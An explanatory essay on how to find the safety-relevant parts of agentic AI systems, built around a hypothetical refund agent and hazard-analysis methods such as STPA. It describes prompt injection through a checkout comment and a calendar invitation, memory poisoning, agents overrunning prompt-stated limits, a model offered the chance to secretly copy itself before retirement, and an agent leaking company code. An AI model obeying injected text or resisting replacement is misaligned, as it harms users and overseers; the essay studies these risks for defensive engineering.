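# Identifying the Safety-Relevant Components of Agentic AI Systems

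## Parts of an agentic system and what makes one safety-relevant

An agentic AI system is a language model and everything that lets it act over several steps: instructions, tools, memory, permissions, and the code that runs the model in a loop. Coding assistants that edit and test software on their own are the best-documented examples. Other systems search the web, file documents or answer customers' questions. Everything in the system except the model's weights is the scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call the harness. A component is any part that a developer can change, remove or replace separately.

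Whether an agentic system does harm depends on more than the model. A model can propose a ruinous payment without doing damage if nothing in the scaffold carries it out. A careful model can also send money to the wrong person because a tool returned an out-of-date record. Making the system safer therefore requires finding out which components matter for a particular harm, and how.

### A support agent that pays refunds

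Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent that can pay refunds. The shop owes a refund if the customer returned the item within 30 days and has not yet received a refund. The harm is paying a refund the shop does not owe.

The system has a model and a page of instructions that states the refund rule. An order-lookup tool fetches the record of an order, including the date of any return, any earlier refund and any comment the customer typed at checkout. A refund tool sends money. After each conversation the model writes a few lines about the customer, and the scaffold shows those notes to the model the next time the same customer gets in touch. The notes are the system's memory, which is information stored outside the model's weights and given back to it later. A retry loop repeats any tool call that gets no answer within ten seconds. A permission check, made up of a few lines of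 ordinary code, reads the order record before every refund and blocks the payment if the record shows no return, a late return or an earlier refund.

### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is stateless, so information from earlier calls is available to it only if the caller puts it back into the prompt. The scaffold supplies the other parts of an agentic system.

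Suppose a customer writes that she sent a kettle back last week and wants to know where her money is. The scaffold first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see at this step. The refund agent's context would hold the refund rule, the two tool descriptions, the notes on this customer and her message, which is a small part of the whole. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the first prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It contains general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, the user's standing instructions and the current directory, followed by the user's message. Each input item in Codex has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have.

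The model then returns either a final reply or a request to call a tool. The request is also text. It contains the tool's name and some arguments, such as an order number, and no money has moved at this point.

The scaffold determines what happens to the request. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes code that checks the request against the tool's schema (a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts) and then runs the tool. Permission rules can also block the call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the model chooses which tools to request, while the developer controls whether the calls execute. When a rule denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. For example, if the permission check blocks a refund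 on one order, the model may request a refund on another.

The scaffold adds the tool's result, or the error message, to the context and sends the longer text to the model. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one. A misleading sentence that entered the context at the second step is still there at the twentieth, unless the scaffold has compacted the conversation by replacing it with a shorter substitute. Some of what the model learned may also be saved to memory and remain available after the conversation ends. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when the loop reaches a limit set by the developer. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on the number of turns by default.

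Anthropic uses "turn" to mean one model response plus the tool calls that follow, while Bolin uses it to mean everything from the user's message to the final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. The term "step" is less ambiguous and means one action and the observation that follows it. A "run" is one complete execution from start to outcome.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular coding agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, have the same core loop as Codex. Developers differ much more in what they build around that loop.

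### What each part can change

The model proposes the system's actions, so swapping the model can change every proposal. Instructions affect the system only by influencing what the model proposes. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that standing guidance is text the model sees, not a rule that anything enforces. If a check must hold, code outside the model's discretion has to enforce it.

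A small comparison in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) of loops in which one coding agent writes and another reviews supports this. A tool called CodeScribe enforced its limits in code, while a similar loop on Claude Code stated its limits only in the prompt. The agents with prompt-only limits frequently exceeded them, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30. There were only a few runs, and the prompt-only agents also had notes from an earlier session, so enforcement was not the only difference between the setups. Still, the result is hardly surprising, because a limit stated in a prompt cannot itself stop a loop.

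Tools determine which actions are possible. If the refund tool is removed, no prompt can produce a payment. Whatever tools return also goes into the context. Memory carries text from one run into another, so a note from March may cause a wrong refund in June. Orchestration is the code that determines when models and tools run, in what order, on what input, and when the run stops. It can turn one proposal into several actions, as a retry loop does.

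Permissions determine which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the system refuses. A sandbox limits running code's access to files, the network and other processes. Gertler and colleagues show that either can fail while the other works. A correctly isolated process can still delete the wrong files inside its own workspace, and no approval rule can contain a process that has already escaped its sandbox. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that other tools have to enforce their own guardrails. A sandbox would do almost nothing to stop the refund agent from issuing wrong refunds, because the refund tool is meant to reach outside the sandbox and move money.

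Sub-agents are additional model loops that the main loop starts, often with their own instructions, context and permissions. Each is another possible source of bad proposals. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 agent projects and found no sub-agents in 30% of them. Several projects appeared to allow deep nesting, but their source code limited or prevented it.

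Instructions, notes, tool results and customer messages all reach the model as text in one context, and the model can confuse them. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a customer of the shop might type into the checkout comment box that a supervisor has approved a refund on this order and that support staff must pay it at once. The order-lookup tool returns the comment with the rest of the record, and the model may obey it. Gertler and colleagues cite a similar reported vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, which was connected to a Supabase database. The agent treated text typed by users like commands from its operators, so a stranger could trigger database operations that only the agent had permission to perform.

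Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent risks, warns that malicious data in an agent's memory leads to persistent attacks. It also describes a dormant rule, hidden in a calendar invitation, that makes the agent open the front door whenever the user later says an unrelated keyword. Attackers can also use deceptive tool descriptions, since the model reads those too.

The failed component in the comment-box case is hard to identify because the lookup tool returned exactly what the record held and the model followed an instruction, as it routinely does.

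### The list of parts is a choice

Published lists divide the system differently. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven subsystems, based on the source code of eleven coding agents. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) lists six components, including the model. Wei investigated 14 modules in each project and kept five dimensions for the comparison.

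| List | Main parts | Memory and context | Permissions and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | 5 | One dimension | One dimension, with audit |
| Gu | 6 | Two components | One layer governs actions |
| Barbaste and colleagues | 7 | One subsystem | One subsystem |
| Gertler and colleagues | 8 | One component | Two components |
| Google | 4 | Memory under orchestration, prompt assembly under perception | Permissions appear as a control, not a component |

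Gu and Wei disagree most plainly about whether memory and context are separate components. Gu treats memory as the durable store, which the context constructor draws on at each step. Gu separates the two because a researcher can change, turn off or measure each of the six components while keeping the same model. Gu concedes, though, that the model and the context constructor are hard to separate, because a stronger model can make up for noisier context. Wei kept memory and context together after finding retention, summarization, persistence and retrieval intertwined in many projects.

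Whether an agent's memory is a separate component can depend on how the system is built. The refund agent's notes are a component because they sit in a table that the shop can empty. But if one routine summarizes a long conversation, adds the summary to the prompt and also saves it as the customer note, turning that routine off changes both the prompt during the run and the notes available afterwards. Any effect on refunds is then the combined result of both changes.

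A list can also leave a part out. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) classifies thirteen open-source coding agents along twelve dimensions. Barbaste and colleagues matched those dimensions to their own seven subsystems, placing four under memory and context and only one, the isolation of running code, under safety and permissions. An analyst who used the twelve dimensions as a checklist for the refund agent would find four headings for the notes and none for the permission check.

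Gertler and colleagues keep a component only if it recurs across systems, has a separable mechanism or failure boundary, and could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost. Those are sensible tests for a standard disclosure form, which is what they are designing. For tracing one harm in one system, recurrence elsewhere hardly matters and separability matters a great deal, since nobody can measure what a part does without varying it alone. (Whether a part would still be the same kind of thing in a different scaffold is a further question.)

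### Three senses of "safety-relevant"

A component is safety-relevant if its failure, normal operation or removal changes the likelihood or severity of a specified harm. The term has three senses. In the *failure* sense, the component can cause the harm by failing. In the *protective* sense, its function is to prevent the harm. In the *effect* sense, changing the component alters the probability of the harm, regardless of its purpose or whether it ever fails.

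Older branches of safety engineering have used these senses separately. Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines an *item important to safety* (2014) only by failure, as one whose malfunction could expose people to radiation. American nuclear regulation began with protection, using "safety-related" for whatever a plant needed to defend against the accidents in its design basis (Federal Register, 2003). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, combines both senses by defining a "safety component" as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Systems that serve only convenience or performance are excluded unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

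In the refund agent, the order-lookup tool is safety-relevant only in the sense that its failure can cause harm. It has no protective purpose, but a wrong record can lead directly to a wrong refund.

The retry loop can cause harm while working as designed. Suppose the payment service sends a refund but its confirmation never arrives. After ten seconds the loop repeats the call. The order record does not yet show the first refund, so the permission check allows the second and the shop pays twice. If the loop had failed to retry, the shop would have paid once. The loop is safety-relevant only in the effect sense.

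There are also parts that are meant to prevent harm but have no effect. For example, the instructions might include a line telling the model never to refund the same order twice. If the permission check already stops every repeat refund that the line would have deterred, deleting the line makes no measurable difference.

The eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, a rule for American nuclear power reactors, has one class for "nonsafety-related" items that perform safety-significant functions and another for "safety-related" items whose functions have low safety significance.

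Nearly every component counts as safety-relevant in the effect sense. Rewording the instructions will slightly change the rate of wrong refunds. Removing the refund tool reduces that rate to zero, but also prevents the refunds the shop owes. A claim of this type is of little use unless it includes the size of the effect and what, if anything, replaces the component. The effect sense also misses backups. If two checks catch the same errors, removing either one makes no difference, but removing both would.

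An engineer can judge the failure and protective senses largely from the design, using hazard analysis to trace harms to parts. The effect sense requires a different type of evidence because it is a claim about causes.

### What a log leaves out

Wei found no explicit trail of security events in 40% of the 70 projects, and a tamper-evident one in only 5%. If the shop did have a perfect log of one wrong refund, the log would show what happened. A note in memory described the customer as someone a supervisor had promised to look after. The warehouse had scanned the wrong parcel, so the order record showed a return that never took place. The customer complained in vague terms, the model requested a refund, the permission check passed it and the money went out.

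The log shows that the note came before the payment, but it cannot show whether the note mattered. Without the note, the model might still have requested the refund based on the record alone, or it might have asked the customer what she wanted.

To find out, the shop can intervene by setting one part of the system to a chosen value, letting the rest work as before and observing what changes. It makes a test copy that moves no real money, then replays the conversation 100 times with the note and 100 times with the note deleted. It needs many runs because the model samples its words partly at random. If the agent pays in 40 of the runs with the note and 5 of the runs without it, the note affects whether the agent pays. If the shop then leaves the note in but corrects the order record, the permission check blocks every refund, which shows that the record also affects whether the agent pays.

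Comparing past conversations with and without notes would not show whether the notes cause wrong refunds. The model may well write more notes about customers who complain a lot, and those customers ask for more refunds. Wrong refunds would then be more common in conversations with notes even if the notes had no effect. Wei's survey found a similar correlation: every project that ran its code in containers (sealed-off environments) also had a policy engine to govern actions, compared with 23% of the other projects. Installing containers does not give a project a policy engine. Teams that worry about safety probably build both, and Wei explicitly declines to interpret such pairings as causal.

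A counterfactual question is narrower because it concerns one run that has already happened. Would the shop have paid *this* refund if the note had been missing and everything else, including chance, had stayed the same? The experiment only partly answers this. If the true rates of wrong refunds are 40% with the note and 5% without it, then at least 35 of every 40 wrong refunds made with the note present depended on it, and at most 5 would have been made anyway. The shop can't tell from these rates whether the refund in its log is one of the 35.

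A structural causal model, an idea that owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, puts both questions on one footing. It is a list of variables with a rule for each, and the rule states how the variable gets its value from its direct causes and from chance. A stripped-down version for the refund agent needs three rules:

- request = f(message, instructions, notes, record, chance)
- approval = g(request, record)
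- payment = request *and* approval

An intervention replaces one rule or input with a fixed value, such as "notes = empty", and leaves the other rules unchanged. To work out a counterfactual, the investigator first infers from the log what the chance term must have been in that run, then makes the change and recalculates the payment. The rules also show that the order record feeds both the request and the approval, which a list of events leaves out. A single false entry can therefore both prompt a refund and disable the check against it.

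Gu similarly writes the performance of an agentic system as a function of its six components, but states that the function has no closed form and serves only to organize the discussion. It lists the inputs but not how each one produces its effect. A model of a real system would also need more than three lines. Because each result goes back into the context, a full model of the system needs a new copy of every variable at every step, and a retry adds another payment. Nobody can write out f for a language model, so in practice investigators use the language model itself in place of the rule and learn what the rule does by rerunning the system with one input changed.

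## Listing the parts and tracing hazards to them

Rerunning the refund agent with one part changed can show whether that part matters, but the shop first has to choose which parts to change. Testing a dozen parts at 200 runs each takes 2,400 replays of a single conversation, and a part that nobody listed never gets tested. The work therefore starts with a list of parts, which an engineer can draw up from the design alone.

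Analysts can list the safety-relevant parts by asking how each part could fail, or by starting from a harm and working back to whatever could cause it. Working back from the harm takes longer, but it also identifies accidents in which every part does what its designers intended.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

The classic part-by-part method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). As the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes it, the analyst divides the system into components, assumes that component failures cause accidents, estimates how likely each failure is and combines the results. This works if components behave the same way alone as they do together, and if no feedback loops connect them. But an agentic system is a feedback loop, since every tool result goes back into the context and shapes the next request.

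Leveson and Thomas describe accidents that this method would miss. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device. The disabled cars halted the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived, even though no part of any car had failed.

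The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was similar. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes how vibration from the unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal, so the software registered the lander as being on the ground and switched off the engines while the lander was still 40 meters up. Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) states that in AI systems, too, a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

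The refund agent's double payment is an accident of this kind. If the payment service takes eleven seconds to confirm a refund, the retry loop has already repeated the call, as its specification requires. An FMEA entry for the loop would probably list "fails to retry" as the failure and a late refund as its effect. An alert analyst might add "retries when it should not", but that isn't a failure under the loop's specification.

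FMEA also finds failures that cause no harm. If the table of customer notes goes offline, a part has failed, but this doesn't cause a wrong refund. A presentation from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, shows failures and unsafe scenarios as two circles that only partly overlap.

### Losses and hazards

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with losses. A loss is an outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable because it takes away something they value. For the shop, the obvious loss is paying refunds it does not owe. Customers are also stakeholders, and their loss is not receiving refunds the shop owes them. If the analysis left customers out, an agent that refused every refund would count as the safest.

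A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. The refund agent has two:

- *Overpayment*: the system has sent more money on an order than the shop owes.
- *Non-payment*: the system has left a refund unpaid that the shop owes.

If the bank returns a mistaken refund the same afternoon, there was a hazard but no loss. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to limit the list to about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component. "The lookup tool returns a wrong record" would be a poor entry because it singles out one cause of overpayment before analysts have looked for others.

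Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, in this case that the system must not send more than the shop owes. The handbook also describes constraints on what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Here, the shop must detect the overpayment and try to recover it. This requires a log of payments and someone or something that compares the log with the orders. Nothing in the agent's design does this, so the list of parts already includes one that the design lacks.

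### Drawing who controls what

The next step is to draw a diagram called a control structure. It shows which parts give commands, which parts carry them out, and what information comes back. Each part that gives commands, called a controller, has a process model, which is its stored picture of the thing it controls, and a rule for choosing commands. The diagram describes functions, so it does not matter which server a part runs on. A command arrow shows that one part directs another, but the lower part may not always obey.

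The refund agent's diagram has the payment service at the bottom. The permission check and the retry loop are above it and determine whether a refund call reaches the service and how many times. The model is above them, and the top level is the staff who write the refund rule, maintain the check and can switch the agent off. Information travels upward, with the order record going to the model and the check, the payment confirmation to the retry loop, and the notes to the model. The warehouse and the customers are at the side of the diagram and supply scans, messages and comments.

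The context serves as the language model's process model. Any false statement that enters the context can therefore have the same effect as a faulty sensor on an aircraft.

Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the diagram sometimes makes flaws obvious, such as a controller without the information it needs. The refund agent has two such flaws. The permission check never receives the payment confirmation, so it can't account for a payment until the order record changes. The staff receive no information at all, so they could leave a faulty agent running for weeks.

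### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In STPA, the analyst then examines each command in the diagram to find when it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four types of unsafe control action: the controller does not give a command the situation requires; it gives a command that causes a hazard; it gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops a command too soon or continues it too long. The last type applies only to commands that have a duration.

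| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model requests a refund | When the shop owes one: non-payment | When the shop owes nothing: overpayment | Before the order record shows a refund already under way: overpayment | Does not apply |
| Permission check blocks a refund | When the shop owes nothing: overpayment | When the shop owes the money: non-payment | After the call has gone to the payment service: overpayment | Does not apply |
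| Retry loop repeats a refund call | When the first call never arrived: non-payment | When the first call has already paid: overpayment | Before a slow confirmation arrives: overpayment | Gives up while the service is briefly down: non-payment |

A full entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "The retry loop repeats the refund call when the payment service has paid but not yet confirmed, which leads to overpayment." The context matters most because retrying is usually correct.

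Analysts should keep an entry even if a safeguard already covers it. For example, the model's request for a refund the shop does not owe stays in the table even though the permission check should block it, because the check may prove inadequate.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. Even if they are, the proof covers only types of command, so the analyst still has to identify the contexts in which commands become unsafe, such as when a payment service takes eleven seconds.

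### From causes to a list

For each unsafe command, the analyst works backward to possible causes. The controller may have broken down, its rule may be flawed, another controller may have given it a bad command, or its process model may be wrong. A sound command can also go wrong in transit or when it is carried out. For instance, the payment service could receive a correct request but pay the wrong amount.

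The double refund needs both the retry loop's ten-second rule and the permission check's out-of-date record. Neither would cause an overpayment alone.

A request for a refund that the shop does not owe has several possible causes. The warehouse may have scanned the wrong parcel, or an old note may describe a promise that no longer holds. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could inject or tamper with the information a controller receives. In the refund agent's case, an adversary could use the comment box at checkout for prompt injection.

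The causes then become constraints on particular parts. For example, the retry loop must not cause a second payment after the first has gone through. The shop could meet this constraint by attaching an identifier to each refund, so that the payment service recognizes a repeated call and pays only once.

| Part | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|
| Model | Can request a refund the shop does not owe, or fail to request one it does |
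| Refund rule in the instructions | Shapes what the model requests |
| Order record and lookup tool | A wrong or late entry misleads both the model and the permission check |
| Checkout comment box | Lets a customer put instructions in front of the model |
| Notes | Carry old claims into new conversations |
| Permission check | Can pass a wrong refund or block a right one |
| Retry loop | Can repeat a payment while working as designed |
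| Refund tool and payment service | Carry out the payment, and may confirm it late |
| Payment log and whoever reviews it | Needed to detect and recover an overpayment |
| Staff who maintain the rule and the check | Can change both, and can switch the agent off |

Some parts, such as the instructions about the agent's tone, stay off the list because no scenario leads from them to either hazard. The shop can test these parts last. The list doesn't show which entries matter most, since that takes experiments or a numerical ranking.

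### Rules for tool calls

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) extend the procedure by turning its results into rules that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Listing events and sending email are each harmless on their own, so the hazard lies in the flow of information from the first to the second.

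Doshi and colleagues first ask what each stakeholder values, then treat the opposite as a loss. The user values privacy, and the event's other attendees value prompt notice of changes. Notification emails must therefore leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change. These requirements leave room for loose interpretation, and nobody could verify that a model had met them. Doshi and colleagues therefore restate them as rules about tool calls. No email may contain data that is private with respect to its recipient, and the agent must follow each change to an event directly with one email to every attendee.

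Code outside the agent then intercepts each call and can block it, let it through, require another call or ask the user to confirm. To do this, the code needs labels on the tools and data, such as "private" or "can write to outside systems". Doshi and colleagues propose requiring these labels in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the agent, written in the Alloy language. A program searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. The guarantee holds only for the model and only up to that length. It also depends on correct labels, since the rules would not protect a private event marked "public"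 by mistake. Doshi and colleagues leave to future work the code that would intercept real tool calls, along with the questions of whether developers can maintain the labels and whether users will tire of the confirmations.

This version of STPA is also simplified. It goes from losses directly to the behaviors that could cause them, without a control structure or the four types of unsafe command. A control structure diagram is useful for a rule such as "one refund per order" because the rule's effect depends on where it is enforced. Code that enforces it between the retry loop and the payment service stops the second payment, but the same code between the model and the retry loop counts only one request, so the shop still pays twice.

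### Applying STPA to frontier AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a much larger system that includes the company around the agent. The agent helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. In one scenario, the scaffold sends a command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory in place. Nothing verifies the wipe, so the scaffold continues as if it had worked. A list of failures would include the bug but could easily omit the missing verification. Another scenario involves no technical fault. Staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish the research.

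Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find such causes. The analysis was based on a published sketch of a safety argument, not on a running system. On the effort required, Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate of preventable incidents relies on hindsight.

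Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a coding agent at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They rejected FMEA and fault trees because those methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts. One of the unsafe commands they found with STPA was a shutdown order that came after the agent had done the damage. A slow approval procedure or an alert waiting in a queue could cause this delay.

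They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to a hazard. Over months, staff might grant more exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and keep the same review process while the volume of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. Staff at the shop could weaken the permission check this way by adding exceptions for loyal customers, one at a time. The check would remain in the diagram but block fewer and fewer refunds. Carlucci and colleagues do not show that this drift happens at any company, since doing so would require operating data that only the companies have.

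### Starting from components and capabilities

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, takes the opposite approach in its Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which starts with what the system contains and can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the framework, which covers components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), design (how agents are connected, access controls and monitoring) and capabilities (actions the system can take on its own).

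Capabilities are the framework's main new idea. Khoo and colleagues argue that analyzing every tool separately would be too detailed, because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. GovTech Singapore's *Elements of agentic systems* lists refunds under "Business Transactions", with payments, purchases and bookings. If the shop's refund tool is a thin layer over the payment company's full interface, thinking about capabilities may reveal that the agent can also charge customers' cards.

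Each risk in the framework needs a source among these elements, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The three ways of failing are that the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The malicious checkout comment fits easily as manipulation of the agent's ability to make transactions. The double refund doesn't fit any of the three, because the agent performed well, nobody manipulated it and, if the confirmation was merely slow, nothing malfunctioned. The hazard categories include data breaches, service disruption, illegal activity and harmful content, but none obviously covers an accidental overpayment.

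The framework identifies hazards that an analysis of wrong refunds would miss. For example, its data category would prompt the shop to ask whether the agent might show one customer another customer's address. Monitoring is a standard element, so it comes up even if the analyst forgets to ask how the shop would detect an overpayment. STPA finds problems of timing, missing information and human decisions that the framework has no specific prompt for. It makes sense for the shop to use the framework's categories to check that its list of losses is complete, then use STPA to trace each loss to its causes.

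Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This makes the register shorter and easier to defend, but it could also remove a hazard that comes from the shop's own ten-second limit.

It is hard to say how much better STPA performs. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons it found every cause the older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. But they advocate the method and cite presentations at their own workshops. Mylius, Doshi and colleagues, and Carlucci and colleagues did not run a component-first method on the same system for comparison.

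### The legal definition

The refund agent probably has no "safety component" under the narrower definition in the EU's amended AI Act, because a wrong refund costs money but doesn't put anyone in danger.

Suppose a hospital used the same design to order doses of medicine. The permission check would meet the legal definition because it fulfils a safety function, and the lookup tool would meet it because its failure or malfunctioning could endanger a patient. The retry loop could order a double dose while working as designed. Because it has no safety function and has not failed, it would fall outside the definition unless a court read "malfunctioning" broadly. An engineer who used the definition as a checklist would therefore miss the same accidents that FMEA misses.

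The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, comes closer to an engineer's view. Its safety and security chapter lists the level of human oversight and access to tools, including other AI systems, among the sources of systemic risk. It also calls for companies to evaluate a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those expected in use. However, the code still treats scaffolding as a factor in the model's risk, and it does not call for the shop, or anyone else who builds an agent, to list the parts of the finished system.

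### Missing parts, tight boundaries and different analysts

It is easy to leave out parts that do not appear in a typical picture of an agent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) builds up a system's risk from the risks of its components. Its catalog includes easily missed items such as absent logs, endless loops and rollbacks that are not idempotent, meaning that running them twice has a different effect from running them once. The refund call has the same defect, since repeating it pays the customer again.

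Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, found similar gaps when they applied STPA to their own software, which uses language models to write STPA analyses. The hazards included an unlogged model call and results that came from different versions of a model with no record of the difference. The refund agent could have the same problem. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, an entry that lists only "model" will not help the shop explain why refunds changed.

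Drawing the system's boundary too tightly also leaves out parts. Leveson and Thomas recommend including everything over which the designers have some control. The shop decides how long to wait for the payment service and whether to attach an identifier to each refund, so its exchange with the service belongs inside the boundary. If the shop included only its own code, it would see the service's slow confirmations as bad luck. A wide boundary, however, makes detail harder to show. Carlucci and colleagues included the whole company, and to keep the diagram readable they used just three controllers and treated mechanisms such as sandboxing as details of larger loops.

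The list also depends on who makes it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. Tetteh and colleagues, who used language models as the analysts, had their software analyze its own design and counted how many of 29 known safety principles appeared in the result. A strong pair of models recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The count relied on matching words, so differences in phrasing may explain part of the gap.

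Their software is meant to limit this dependence by creating a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But the model also writes the control structure in free form, so any controller it leaves out gets no entries. Across models from five vendors, the software listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. Tetteh and colleagues call this stable, but the range seems too wide for that, even if some of the spread comes from differences between the systems.

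Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write the causal scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps. It applies to the last step, after the analyst has already drawn the diagram. An easier precaution is for two engineers to draw the refund agent's control structure separately and compare the results, so that they notice if only one of them has drawn the retry loop.

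## Whether a component's kind depends on its scaffold

The refund agent's hazard list has one entry for the model, which is enough while the model has one job. Suppose the shop now gives it three jobs. The model still decides what to do for each customer and requests refunds. A separate call to the same model, with different instructions, approves or rejects each proposed refund. Another call condenses the finished conversation into notes for next time. The system now has a planner, a judge and a summarizer that all run on the same weights.

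These names are kinds, meaning categories that engineers use for safety. If identical weights make the three components one kind, the shop can test the model once and rely on the result in every job. If the components are three kinds, the shop needs three sets of tests, because the jobs fail in different ways.

| Job | How it can lead to a wrong refund | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Requests a refund the shop does not owe | Wrong requests in simulated conversations |
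| Judge | Approves a wrong request | Wrong approvals and wrong rejections on cases with known answers |
| Summarizer | Records a promise that nobody made | Notes compared with the conversations behind them |

A model can write accurate notes and still approve far too many refunds. But the three components aren't independent, because a new version of the model changes all of them at once, and the judge may miss the same problems the planner misses.

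### Kinds in the weights

On the intrinsic view, a component's kind depends only on the component itself. For a model, that means its dispositions, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. These come from the model's weights, which stay the same when a developer moves the model to another scaffold. If the model tends to obey commands hidden in text, that one weakness would explain how a single malicious checkout comment could make the planner request a refund, the judge approve it and the summarizer record a false promise.

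This view also explains why a safe system can contain an unsafe model. *Unfinkable dispositions* discusses antidotes, which stop a poison from killing without changing the poison. The refund agent's permission check works the same way. The model might request twenty wrong refunds a day while the check blocks every one, so the payment records show no errors. If the shop reused the model in a system without the check, the wrong refunds would be paid.

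Testers cannot observe a disposition directly, only what the model does in some setting. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines the assumption that a model's answers to short written scenarios predict its behavior as an agent. In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. A real agent in that position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement.

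Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify three other differences. An agent composes long sequences of tool calls instead of picking from a few offered answers. It gets feedback after each step. Its scaffold also changes how the model processes information by prompting it to plan and supplying memory. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, though they call this evidence preliminary.

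A defender of the intrinsic view can reply that a model that refuses in chat and complies in an agent loop has a single disposition to do both. That may be true, but this description of the disposition includes the scaffold. A tester who has only seen the model in chat still doesn't know what it will do in the loop.

### Kinds as roles

On the relational view, a component's kind is its role in the system around it. The idea comes from the philosophy of biology. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) treats a part's function as a capacity that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it. Philosophers before him had almost always assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* develops Cummins's account further. The refund agent can remember customers partly because the model can shorten text. If the shop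 used the same model to shorten product descriptions, that capacity would explain nothing about memory or refunds.

Very different things can fill the same role, which philosophers call multiple realizability. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) connects this idea with properties defined by a purpose or by a contribution to some end. In *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, the grader that scores each answer is a deterministic program, while the shop's judge is a language model. A hazard analyst has good reason to put them in one category, since both exist to catch bad output and cause trouble when they let it through.

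Even some dispositions depend on surroundings. *The metaphysics of dispositions* gives vulnerability as an example. The refund agent is vulnerable to a malicious checkout comment only if the scaffold shows checkout comments to the model. If the shop removes the comment field from the lookup result, the agent is no longer vulnerable, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

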